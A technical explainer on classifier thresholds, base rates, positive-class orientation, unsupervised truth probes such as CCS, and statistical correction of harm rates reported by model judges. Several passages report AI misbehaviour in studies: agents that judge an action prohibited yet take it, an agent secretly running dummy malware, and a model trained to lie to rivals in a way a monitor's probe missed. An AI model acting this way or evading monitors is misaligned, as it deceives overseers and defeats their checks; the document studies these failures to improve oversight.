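The table below compares the rules on the idealized classifier, again counting a miss as 20 false alarms. The second column gives the base rate each rule implicitly assumes, which is the rate at which its threshold would be the best choice. The last three columns give the total loss for 10,000 outputs, measured in false alarms, at three true base rates. The averaged rule weights base rates from 0.1% to 10% equally on the log-odds scale, and the minimax rule allows any base rate.

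| Rule | Base rate at which its threshold is best | Cost at 0.1% | Cost at 1% | Cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for the true base rate | – | 110 | 540 | 1,750 |
| FPR of 1% | 0.4% | 150 | 600 | 5,100 |
| Lowest average cost | 2.2% | 410 | 600 | 2,510 |
| Largest J | 4.8% | 680 | 800 | 1,940 |
| Minimax | 33% | 2,320 | 2,320 | 2,320 |
| Median | 75–82% | 4,990 | 4,900 | 4,040 |
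| Flag nothing | – | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

The 1% cap does very well when positives are rare, but at a base rate of 10% its loss is almost three times that of the best threshold. Maximizing J does well at 10% because its hidden base rate, 4.8%, is fairly close. The minimax rule has the same loss at every base rate, as intended, but at 0.1% and 1% flagging nothing would give a lower loss. The median's threshold varies with the population, so its hidden base rate is a range.

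These figures depend on the classifier and the costs, but the second column is worth calculating for any threshold, because an engineer with no estimate of π may still know enough to rule out 33% or 80%. If the score is calibrated at a base rate of one half, the hidden base rate, expressed as odds, is cost(FP)/cost(FN) divided by the threshold, also expressed as odds.

### Perfect ranking with a useless threshold

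A threshold can also fail for reasons other than the base rate. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in language model agents that choose which software tools to use. In a simulated workspace, they gave three models the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model judged whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked, and in the other it chose its next action. They trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell permitted actions from prohibited ones while the model was judging. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to its activations while it was choosing.

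In a separate test of calibration, each probe's weights were kept and only its threshold was reset, using labels from 12 scenarios. The result was measured on 48 other scenarios, and the procedure was repeated over five splits of the data. The table shows results for one layer from each model.

| Model | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, inherited threshold | Balanced accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
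| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| Gemma3-27B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.997 | 0.521 | 0.924 |

With the inherited threshold, the Qwen and Gemma probes did no better than guessing, even though they ranked the cases perfectly. Moving from judging to choosing probably shifted all the scores to one side of the threshold, so each probe gave every case the same label. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so a change in the base rate can't explain the failure, and correcting the prior with the right base rates wouldn't have fixed it. The distribution of scores within each class had moved, which violates the label shift assumption.

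Twelve labelled scenarios were enough for the repair because the classes were so far apart that almost any threshold between them would have worked. This test was also easier than the study's main test, which used kinds of scenario that the probes had not been trained on. The best AUROCs in the main test were 0.875 for Qwen, 0.840 for Gemma and 0.756 for Mistral. The classes overlapped much more there, so a few labels would determine the threshold less precisely.

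Older classifiers can also rank well but have a poor default threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the newsgroup posts, using labels guessed from keywords. Its AUROC was 0.968, but its F1 score at the default threshold was 47.2, about the same as flagging nothing. Flagging the 11% of posts it ranked highest raised the F1 score to 89.6.

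Flores and colleagues used an established severity score to predict which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The score separated patients by risk better among African American patients than among white patients, with a noticeably higher AUROC. But its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients, so when thresholds were set from those probabilities, its accuracy was lower for them than for white patients across the whole range of base rates examined. The public dataset contained too few African American patients to generalize from this result.

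### Truth probes that assume balanced answers

Some probes have a base rate built into their training. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022, tries to detect whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. It doesn't use labels, so it can be tried on questions where nobody has trusted ones. CCS turns each question into two statements, such as "Is a cat a mammal? Yes" and "Is a cat a mammal? No", and records the model's activations for both. One of the two must be true, so CCS looks for a direction in the activations along which the two statements in each pair get confident and opposite values.

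The two statements also differ in their last word, and the model represents that difference strongly. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activation from every "No" statement. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) pointed out that this step works as intended only if "yes" is the right answer to half the questions. If "yes" is right more often, the "Yes" statements are mostly true, so their average contains some of the signal for truth, and subtracting the average removes that signal too.

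The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Let true statements have a value of 1 along the truth direction and false statements −1, and let p be the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". The "Yes" statements then average 2p − 1, and the "No" statements 1 − 2p. The probe answers "yes" when the "Yes" statement has the higher value, so the gap between the two decides the answer. Subtracting the averages changes the gap

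- from 2 to 4(1 − p) when the right answer is "yes"
- from −2 to −4p when the right answer is "no".

When p is 0.5, nothing changes. When p is 0.9, the gaps are 0.4 and −3.6, so most questions fall close to the threshold of zero. If random variation in the gap has a standard deviation of 1, the probe's accuracy falls from 98% to 69%. Its AUROC stays at 0.998 because the subtraction moves every gap by the same amount. So far, the only problem is where the threshold falls, much as when cutting at the median.

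But CCS also has to find the truth direction, and the subtraction makes that harder. In the simplified case, truth contributes 16p(1 − p) to the variance of the gap. This falls from 4 when the answers are balanced to 1.44 when p is 0.9 and 0.16 when p is 0.99. Another feature, such as the tone of the text, can then account for more of the variance, and CCS may find that feature instead. A probe that has found the wrong direction also ranks statements badly, which a new threshold won't fix. When every answer is "yes", no average difference between true and false statements remains, and Angsten and Hays expect an accuracy of 50%.

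Angsten and Hays tested the argument on balanced datasets from the original CCS experiments by removing some of the questions with one of the two answers. On IMDB film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the fall was smaller, becoming considerable at 10/90. The drop in AUROC suggests that imbalance did more than misplace the threshold. CCS was surprisingly robust on some datasets, and Angsten and Hays, who were new to the field, were cautious about how much the problem would matter in practice. They worried about questions such as whether a plan would be catastrophic for humanity, to which the right answer should nearly always be "no". Balancing a dataset of such questions requires labels, which CCS is meant to do without.

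Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider set of methods on imbalanced training data. In one experiment, they used solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and varied the share of correct solutions in training from 0 to 100%. They measured how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set, using labels to decide which end of a probe's score meant "correct".

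When all the training solutions were correct, CCS did much worse than with balanced data, as the argument about averages predicts. So did a simpler probe that uses the main direction of variation in the gaps (the first principal component). But when all the solutions were incorrect, both did at least as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising. The argument predicts the same outcome at both extremes, so it can't be the whole explanation. One possibility, which they did not test, is that a model represents some wrong solutions as much more plausible than others, so some variation related to truth remains after the subtraction.

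The other experiment was closer to a real safety task. Each case was a sequence of ten computer commands from tests of an AI agent, which had either carried out its task honestly or secretly downloaded and run a dummy malware file. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, and each method had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. At 99% and 100%, the only method with an AUROC above 0.75 was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that what it learned about truth would carry over. Its AUROC was 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, and the share of safe sequences couldn't affect it because it wasn't trained on that set. On Llama 3.1 8B its AUROC was only 0.67, whereas CCS reached 0.75 on balanced data.

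*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan et al., 2026), a summary of the work, reports that the unsupervised methods were already weak on balanced command data, partly because features such as length stood out more than safety, and that imbalance often made them worse. A method could also have gained some of its AUROC by recognizing a weaker model's style, because that model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

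As a partial remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest labeling the training cases roughly with a weak classifier, such as the model's own direct answers, and resampling them until the two classes look equally common. They did not test this, and they warn that the rough labels could reflect a misleading feature instead of the true class. Without trusted labels from deployment, nobody would notice such a mistake until it caused visible harm.

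## Which class counts as positive, and what it does to reported accuracy

Canavan and colleagues used labels to decide which end of a probe's score meant "correct". Every classifier depends on a choice like this, and two ways of changing it are easy to confuse. Renaming the positive class, say from "harmful" to "harmless", changes only what the results are called. Reversing the score changes the decisions, because the classifier then flags the cases it used to pass.

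### Renaming and reversing the same judge

Collot and colleagues describe Judge A, which checked 1,000 outputs with trusted labels for policy violations. It flagged 63 of the 83 violations and missed the other 20. It also flagged 133 of the 917 safe outputs and passed the other 784. The table shows the results with violations as the positive class, with safe outputs as the positive class, and with every verdict reversed.

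| Measure | "Violating" is positive | "Safe" is positive | Verdicts reversed ("violating" is positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 84.7% | 15.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| Precision | 32.1% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 91.1% | 4.5% |

Switching which class is called positive swaps true positives with true negatives, and false positives with false negatives. The number of correct verdicts stays the same, so accuracy does too. The TPR and the specificity swap values, which leaves their average and Youden's J unchanged. The AUROC also stays the same if the engineer reverses the score, because a violation that ranks above a safe output for harm ranks below it for safety.

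Precision changes because it now describes different cases. With "violating" as the positive class, it is the share of flagged outputs that are violations, 63 out of 196. With "safe" as the positive class, it is the share of passed outputs that are safe, 784 out of 804. F1 changes because its formula,

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN),

leaves out the true negatives (TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives). Under the first name, F1 ignores the 784 safe outputs that Judge A correctly passed. Under the second, those outputs are the true positives and dominate the result. An F1 score therefore means little unless the report also names the positive class.

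### Choosing between two judges

Collot and colleagues compare Judge A with a more cautious Judge B on the same 1,000 outputs. Judge B found only 47 of the violations but raised 69 false alarms, compared with Judge A's 133. The last column shows the results for a program that flags nothing.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| F1, "violating" is positive | 45.2% | 47.2% | 0% |
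| F1, "safe" is positive | 91.1% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

Judge B scores higher than Judge A on accuracy and both versions of F1, but the program that flags nothing scores higher than both judges on two of these three measures. Judge A scores higher than Judge B on J and balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider Judge A the right choice for comparing how often different models break the rules, because it preserves 61% of the difference between two models' true rates, compared with only 49% for Judge B.

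This argument leaves out random variation, which is larger for Judge A because it flags more outputs. If q is the share of outputs a judge flags, the judge's ability to detect a small difference depends on J ÷ √[q(1 − q)]. At a base rate of 8.3%, this is 1.55 for Judge A and 1.53 for Judge B, so they are almost equally useful. At 30%, Judge B would need about 23% more outputs than Judge A to detect the same difference, while at 1%, Judge A would need about 11% more than Judge B. J is a good guide when violations are fairly common, but choosing by J can favor the slightly worse judge when they are rare.

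Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scenarios. Each had three judges with random error rates and five models with violation rates between 1% and 50%. They selected one judge by each measure, then checked whether it had the highest ranking accuracy, which is the share of model pairs a judge puts in the right order.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss of ranking accuracy |
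|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of balanced accuracy. It draws each judge's TPR and FPR independently between 0 and 1, so half of the judges flag safe outputs at a higher rate than violations. Accuracy can rank such a judge above a better one. At a base rate of 5%, a judge with a TPR of 0.05 and an FPR of 0.10 has an accuracy of 86%, whereas one with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 has an accuracy of 71%. Balanced accuracy avoids this mistake, but few developers would consider a judge with a negative J.

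Precision matters more to an operator who has to act on each flag. On the 1,000 outputs, Judge A finds 16 more violations than Judge B and raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. If the base rate fell to 1% and the error rates stayed the same, Judge A would raise about 36 extra false alarms for each extra violation it found, and precision would be 5.0% for Judge A and 7.1% for Judge B. A moderation team should then choose Judge A only if a miss is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm. Collot and colleagues accept that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision, and they advise also looking at the full confusion table.

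### How accuracy can hide a reversal

Reversing every verdict changes accuracy to 1 minus its old value, as the first table shows. The AUROC changes in the same way, because every positive that used to score above a given negative now scores below it. A large reversal like this is easy to notice. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), for example, the judges answer "YES" if a response is harmless and "NO" if it is harmful, so a program that counted "YES" as a flag would reverse every verdict. The judges' labels agreed with human labels about 94% of the time, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses per language. After a reversal, agreement would have been about 6%.

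A reversal is much harder to notice if the engineer sets the threshold by the expected number of flags. Suppose 5% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a classifier scores every harmless output above every harmful one. The engineer expects 500 harmful outputs and flags the 500 with the highest scores. All 500 flags are false alarms, and the classifier misses all 500 harmful outputs, but it classifies the other 9,000 correctly, so its accuracy is 90%.

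Flagging 5% of the outputs at random would give an accuracy of 90.5%, so accuracy barely distinguishes the worst possible ranking from no ranking at all. With a TPR of 0 and an FPR of 500/9,500, J is −0.05, which is also easy to mistake for guessing. Only the AUROC, which is 0, shows that reversing the score would make the classifier perfect.

Reversing a classifier's ranking changes its accuracy to 1 minus the old value only if the threshold is mirrored too. The correct version of this classifier flags the 500 harmful outputs and has 100% accuracy. The reversed version, with a mirrored threshold, flags the other 9,500 outputs, so its accuracy is 0. Moving its threshold back to 500 flags raises accuracy to 90% without correcting any mistakes in the ranking.

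### Probes that don't know which end means "true"

Some methods produce a score with no built-in orientation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced CCS, the method that looks for a truth direction in a model's activations without using labels. For each question, a CCS probe gives a probability p₁ that the "Yes" statement is true and a probability p₂ that the "No" statement is true. Training minimizes

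[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [min(p₁, p₂)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Suppose the right answer is "yes". A probe that gives p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, and so does a probe that wrongly gives p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.9. Swapping the two probabilities never changes the loss, so training can separate the statements into two groups without revealing which group is true.

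Methods based on principal components have the same problem for a simpler reason. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS, points out that the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If one direction captures the most variation in the activations, the opposite direction captures exactly as much.

Burns and colleagues scored both ways of assigning "yes" and "no" on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) did the same. Choosing the higher accuracy uses the test labels, so it raises the reported accuracy of a probe that has learned nothing.

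The size of the effect is easy to derive for a program that guesses at random on n questions. Its accuracy has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. Whenever the accuracy is below 0.5, the rule replaces it with the value the same distance above. The reported figure is therefore 0.5 plus the distance from 0.5, and for a roughly normal distribution that distance averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The expected accuracy is about

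0.5 + 0.4/√n.

Burns and colleagues mostly used test sets of 400 questions with balanced answers. If the positive class is whichever one gives the higher accuracy, a random guesser would score 52% on average on such a set, 54% with 100 questions and 58% with 25. A good probe gains almost nothing from this rule, because its accuracy is very unlikely to fall below 50% by chance. CCS averaged 71.2% across models and datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting their answers to be half "yes" and half "no". Random guessing can't explain 71.2%, but the average may include datasets on which the probe was close to chance and benefited from the rule.

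Random probes are a harder baseline to beat than random guesses. A probe with random weights gives consistent answers to similar questions, so it may be right 70% of the time on a dataset or wrong 70% of the time, and its reported accuracy under the rule is 70% in both cases. If the true accuracies of random probes were spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average reported accuracy would be about 62%, and a larger test set would not lower it. Untrained probes score well above 50% under this rule on some datasets, although CCS beats them.

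For this reason, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, used probes with random weights as the baseline a trained probe should exceed. Canavan and colleagues also included random probes, but they still used test labels to choose the orientation of unsupervised probes, by AUROC instead of accuracy. This choice benefits both random and trained probes, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing trained probes with 50%.

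Computing AUROC from the same scores with each class as positive, then reporting the higher value, can inflate results more when positives are rare. For random scores on a balanced test set of 400 cases, the higher value averages about 0.52. With only 10 positives, it averages about 0.57, even with many more negatives.

### When the probe has found something else

Choosing the right orientation helps only if the probe tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that follows that feature can have the lowest possible CCS loss. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether a review was positive. Two of these methods instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" well, as did CCS with many of its random starting points.

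A probe can also have the right orientation in one setting and the wrong one in another. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this in a simple game. A prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and a speaker who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell the ally the truth and give the rival the opposite value. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by rewarding it for playing well, until it answered every rival falsely in the test.

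Jayabahu then used labels to train a truth probe on the conversations with allies. On the conversations with rivals, its average AUROC was 0.006. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, so this result doesn't show that the model had hidden the truth. The probe may have learned the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the true value. The two always match with allies, so the training labels can't distinguish them, but they are always opposite with rivals. A probe that had learned the expected answer would therefore rank the rival conversations almost perfectly in reverse.

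Reporting the better of the two orientations would have turned 0.006 into 0.994 and hidden the failure. A monitor has to use the same orientation in all conversations, and this monitor would have failed when the model was lying. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the rivals. That probe had about twice as many training examples and saw labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt.

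The reversal did not occur in two other models trained on the same game, which learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the secret value. Probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on these models' conversations with rivals. Jayabahu also found that retraining a probe can cause a reversal. Probes retrained for each of 14 versions of another model's system prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe trained on a separate reference prompt scored at least 0.875 on all 14.

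### Ways to choose the orientation

A few labelled examples are usually enough to choose a probe's orientation, provided they are separate from the test set. If a probe is right 90% of the time in its correct orientation, picking the orientation that gets most of five labelled questions right will give the wrong one less than 1% of the time. For a probe that is right 71% of the time, the error rate is about 15% with five labels and about 1% with 25. EleutherAI chose the orientation using the AUROC on a set of labelled examples, which requires both classes. At a base rate of 1%, 25 random cases will usually contain no positives, so an engineer has to look for some. As the game with allies and rivals shows, the labelled cases should also cover every setting in which the probe will operate.

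Platt scaling can also choose which class counts as positive while calibrating the score, because a negative multiplier on the log-odds reverses which class gets the higher scores. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for probes, includes this scaling in its version of CCS to avoid ambiguity about the positive class. Platt scaling normally requires labels, so it is best seen as another way of using a few labels.

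In ordinary CCS, the probe's random starting values determine its orientation. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) presents Glia, a method that can work without labels and uses a confidence criterion to choose the best probe from an ensemble. Confidence alone can't determine the orientation, though, because a probe and its exact reverse have equal confidence.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to tell which of a probe's two groups is the false one without using labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one should be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" should therefore give a false statement, and joining them with "or" a true one. Whichever group the probe puts the "and" statement in is the false group. This works only if the model represents the truth of combined statements and the probe separates statements by truth.

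If an engineer is sure that fewer than half of the cases are positive, the smaller group should be the positive one. This rough knowledge of the base rate is also enough to choose between the 20% and 80% solutions for several classifiers. But a probe such as CCS may not find the right groups when one class is rare, because of how it subtracts averages.

Testing whether a probe is consistent doesn't reveal its orientation. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair harmful statements with safe counterparts and ask whether a probe treats the two as opposites. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is roughly the probability that the model agrees with both statements or rejects both. If the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 and the harmful one 0.14, the index is

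0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86 = 0.20,

which is low, as it should be. A reversed probe would give 0.08 and 0.86 and have exactly the same index. Without labels, a model that believes the harmful statements therefore looks the same as a model that believes the safe ones but has a reversed probe.

### Reversal and the estimated base rate

Reversing a judge's verdicts doesn't change the base rate estimated by inversion, as long as the flagged rate, the TPR and the FPR all use the reversed verdicts. Each rate becomes 1 minus its old value, so the formula's numerator (flagged rate − FPR) and denominator (J) both change sign, and their ratio stays the same. For the chatbot classifier in live traffic, the reversed flagged rate is 0.9415, the TPR is 0.10 and the FPR is 0.95, which give an estimate of −0.0085 ÷ −0.85, or 1%, as before.

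The estimate goes wrong if the reversal affects only the calibration set or only the live data. This could happen if two teams ran the same judge but read its answers differently. In both cases the formula gives

(1 − flagged rate − FPR) ÷ J = (1 − 2 × FPR) ÷ J − π,

where the FPR and J are those of the correctly oriented judge. For the chatbot classifier this is 1.059 − π. At a true base rate of 1%, the estimate is 104.9%, which is impossible and therefore a useful warning, unless the software automatically replaces it with 100%. At a true base rate of 30%, the estimate is a plausible 76%. The trend is wrong as well, because a rise in harm from 20% to 30% would look like a fall from 86% to 76%.

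Reversed labels may be easier to detect when the judge is less accurate. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the language model Haiku labelled about 1.25 million comments on news articles and flagged 22.3% as toxic, with a TPR of 0.651 and an FPR of 0.188. Correcting for these error rates gives a base rate of 7.6%. If someone reversed only the live labels, the estimate would be 127%, and any true base rate below about 35% would produce an estimate above 100%.

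EM has no such protection because it uses the scores as given. In the earlier example with 100 cases, reversing the scores would give 26 cases a score of 0.1 and 74 a score of 0.9, and EM would converge to 80% instead of 20%. Platt scaling on labelled cases with the same reversal would correct this by fitting a multiplier of −1.

Switching which class is called positive causes no problems for either method. If "harmless" becomes the positive class throughout, the estimated positive rate for the chatbot changes from 1% to 99%, which is correct because 99% of the outputs are harmless.

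### "Is this safe?" or "Is this harmful?"

Reversing a judge's answers after the fact can give different results from asking it the opposite question, because language models often answer inconsistently. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is this harmful?" and "Is this safe?"

Most of the evidence comes from tasks other than safety grading. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, found that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact when a question presupposes a different answer. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests each conclusion in affirmative and negated forms. It warns that a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, and uses pairs such as "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?" to make the two forms more alike.

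Even a slight bias toward "yes" would matter for a judge. The base rate is 1%, so suppose the chatbot classifier were a judge that returned "yes" for 5% of outputs regardless of their content and judged the rest as before.

| Question | TPR | FPR | J | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this harmful?" ("yes" is a flag) | 0.905 | 0.098 | 0.81 | 10.6% |
| "Is this safe?" ("no" is a flag) | 0.855 | 0.048 | 0.81 | 5.6% |

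Asking "Is this harmful?" gives almost twice the reported rate of harm that asking "Is this safe?" does, although J is the same for both. Inversion would give the correct 1% with either question, provided the calibration set and the live data used the same one. If the engineer measured the error rates with "Is this safe?" but asked "Is this harmful?" in live traffic, the estimate would be 7.2%. If the questions were swapped, the estimate would be negative.

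Two judge prompts that ask different questions may produce different results just because of their wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge, the language model Sonnet, 12 prompts for grading the responses of six models. Depending on the prompt, Sonnet called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. On average across the six models, the harmful rate varied by 13.4 percentage points over all 12 prompts, and by 10.8 points between prompts that differed only in surface wording. Researchers who compare one "safe" prompt with one "harmful" prompt could easily mistake an effect of wording for an effect of the question, so they should test several versions of each.

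An engineer can test a judge for inconsistency without labels by asking it both questions about each output. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), an audit of how negation affects models' answers to moral dilemmas, relies on the known logical relation between a proposal and its negation. For a judge, "yes" to both questions or "no" to both is a contradiction. In the example above, if the automatic "yes" answers were independent for the two questions, about 5% of outputs would get "yes" twice and none would get "no" twice, revealing the preference for "yes". A judge that always gave opposite answers would pass this check even if all its verdicts were wrong.

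## Correcting the rate of harm that a model judge reports

A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot produces harmful outputs usually can't afford to have people read enough of them. Instead, a model judge grades many thousands of outputs, people label a few hundred, and the developer combines the grades and labels to estimate the true rate of harm, π.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a full procedure for this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (released in November 2025 and presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026). They use inversion, which subtracts the FPR from the flagged rate and divides the result by J. They grade answers, so their positive class is "correct". The same method works for harm, and the formulas here treat harmful outputs as positive.

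### The corrected rate and its margin of error

The flagged rate overstates harm when harm is rare and understates it when harm is common. False alarms and misses cancel at a base rate of

FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR),

which is one third for the chatbot classifier but only 3.2% at its higher threshold (TPR 0.70, FPR 0.01).

Inversion would remove this bias completely if the developer knew the TPR and FPR. In practice both come from a calibration set, so the corrected rate has three sources of random error. Its variance is approximately

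[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] ÷ J²,

where q is the flagged rate, n is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful cases in the calibration set. The first term shrinks as the judge grades more outputs, which is cheap. The other two shrink only when people label more cases. A low J magnifies all three.

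Lee and colleagues' 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, after small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when counts are low. They tested it on a simulated judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, using 1,000 test cases and 200 calibration cases split evenly between the classes. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies from 0 to 100%. The corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every accuracy. An interval around the raw rate almost never did, except at a few accuracies where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

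The corrected intervals are wide, however. At a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula gives an interval that extends about 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. Even with unlimited test cases it would extend about 9 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

Dividing the labels unevenly between the classes can help. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set, for example ten cases of each class, and then choosing

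m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1/q − 1) × √[FPR ÷ (1 − TPR)].

For the chatbot classifier at a base rate of 1%, this ratio is about 11 to 1. With 400 labels and unlimited judged outputs, an even split between harmless and harmful cases gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, while 368 harmless and 32 harmful cases give 1.3. The developer has to find cases of each class without relying on the judge's verdicts, because picking outputs that the judge flagged would inflate the estimates of both its TPR and its FPR.

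Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. They estimated how often each of six models won, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as the calibration set. The correction removed most of the bias for every model. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

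Correction can make a ranking of models worse when the intervals are this wide. The table shows how often each method ranked all six models correctly over 100 random splits of the data.

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw rates | Corrected rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

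GPT-4.1's raw rates already gave nearly the right order, so with few labels the correction mostly added noise.

### When the judge is not worth using

The developer could instead spend the same labels on a random sample of the outputs and report the share that people call harmful. This has no bias to correct, and its variance is π(1 − π)/m for m labels. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge does better, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited outputs and the calibration set is a large random sample. The condition is

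π(1 − π) × J² > (1 − π) × FPR(1 − FPR) + π × TPR(1 − TPR).

The chatbot classifier meets this condition only when between about 8% and 87% of outputs are harmful. If the TPR and specificity are equal, the correction isn't worthwhile at any base rate unless both exceed 85%. Even for a judge that is right 99% of the time on both classes, the correction doesn't help when the base rate is below about 1%.

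None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues placed on this scale met the condition on Chatbot Arena, so human labels alone would have given a more precise win rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. Votes on Chatbot Arena partly reflect taste, which probably limits how accurate any judge can appear there. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition.

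Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing its bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. The limit matters most to developers of the newest models, who may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

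The advantage of a calibration set over direct labelling is that the developer may be able to reuse it next month, or for another model, if the judge's error rates stay the same.

### The disagreement over estimators

Inversion has a rival called prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It doesn't estimate the TPR or FPR. Instead it measures the judge's average error on the labelled cases, counting each harmful label or verdict as 1 and each harmless one as 0:

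estimate = flagged rate + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled cases.

Suppose people label a random sample of the chatbot's live traffic. They should find about 1% of it harmful, while the judge flags 5.85%, so the average error is −4.85 percentage points. Adding this error to the flagged rate on the remaining traffic gives 1%.

A tuned version, PPI++, decides how much to rely on the judge:

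estimate = share of labelled cases that are harmful + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled cases − flagged rate on labelled cases).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match those labels. For the chatbot classifier, the best value is about 0.15 when 1% of outputs are harmful, because most of the classifier's flags are then false alarms.

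Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, for the case where the labelled cases are a random sample of the population. They prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than inversion unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible from yes-or-no verdicts. Fitting π, the TPR and the FPR jointly by maximum likelihood does equally well. The constrained version in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population.

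In simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time on each class, inversion's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. Chen and colleagues then used Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Their calibration set was a random tenth of the 414 to 494 votes for each pair. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for inversion, where a width of 1 would cover every possible win rate. But averaging the 41 to 49 human calibration votes directly would give an interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so none of the methods seems to have gained anything from the judge in this test.

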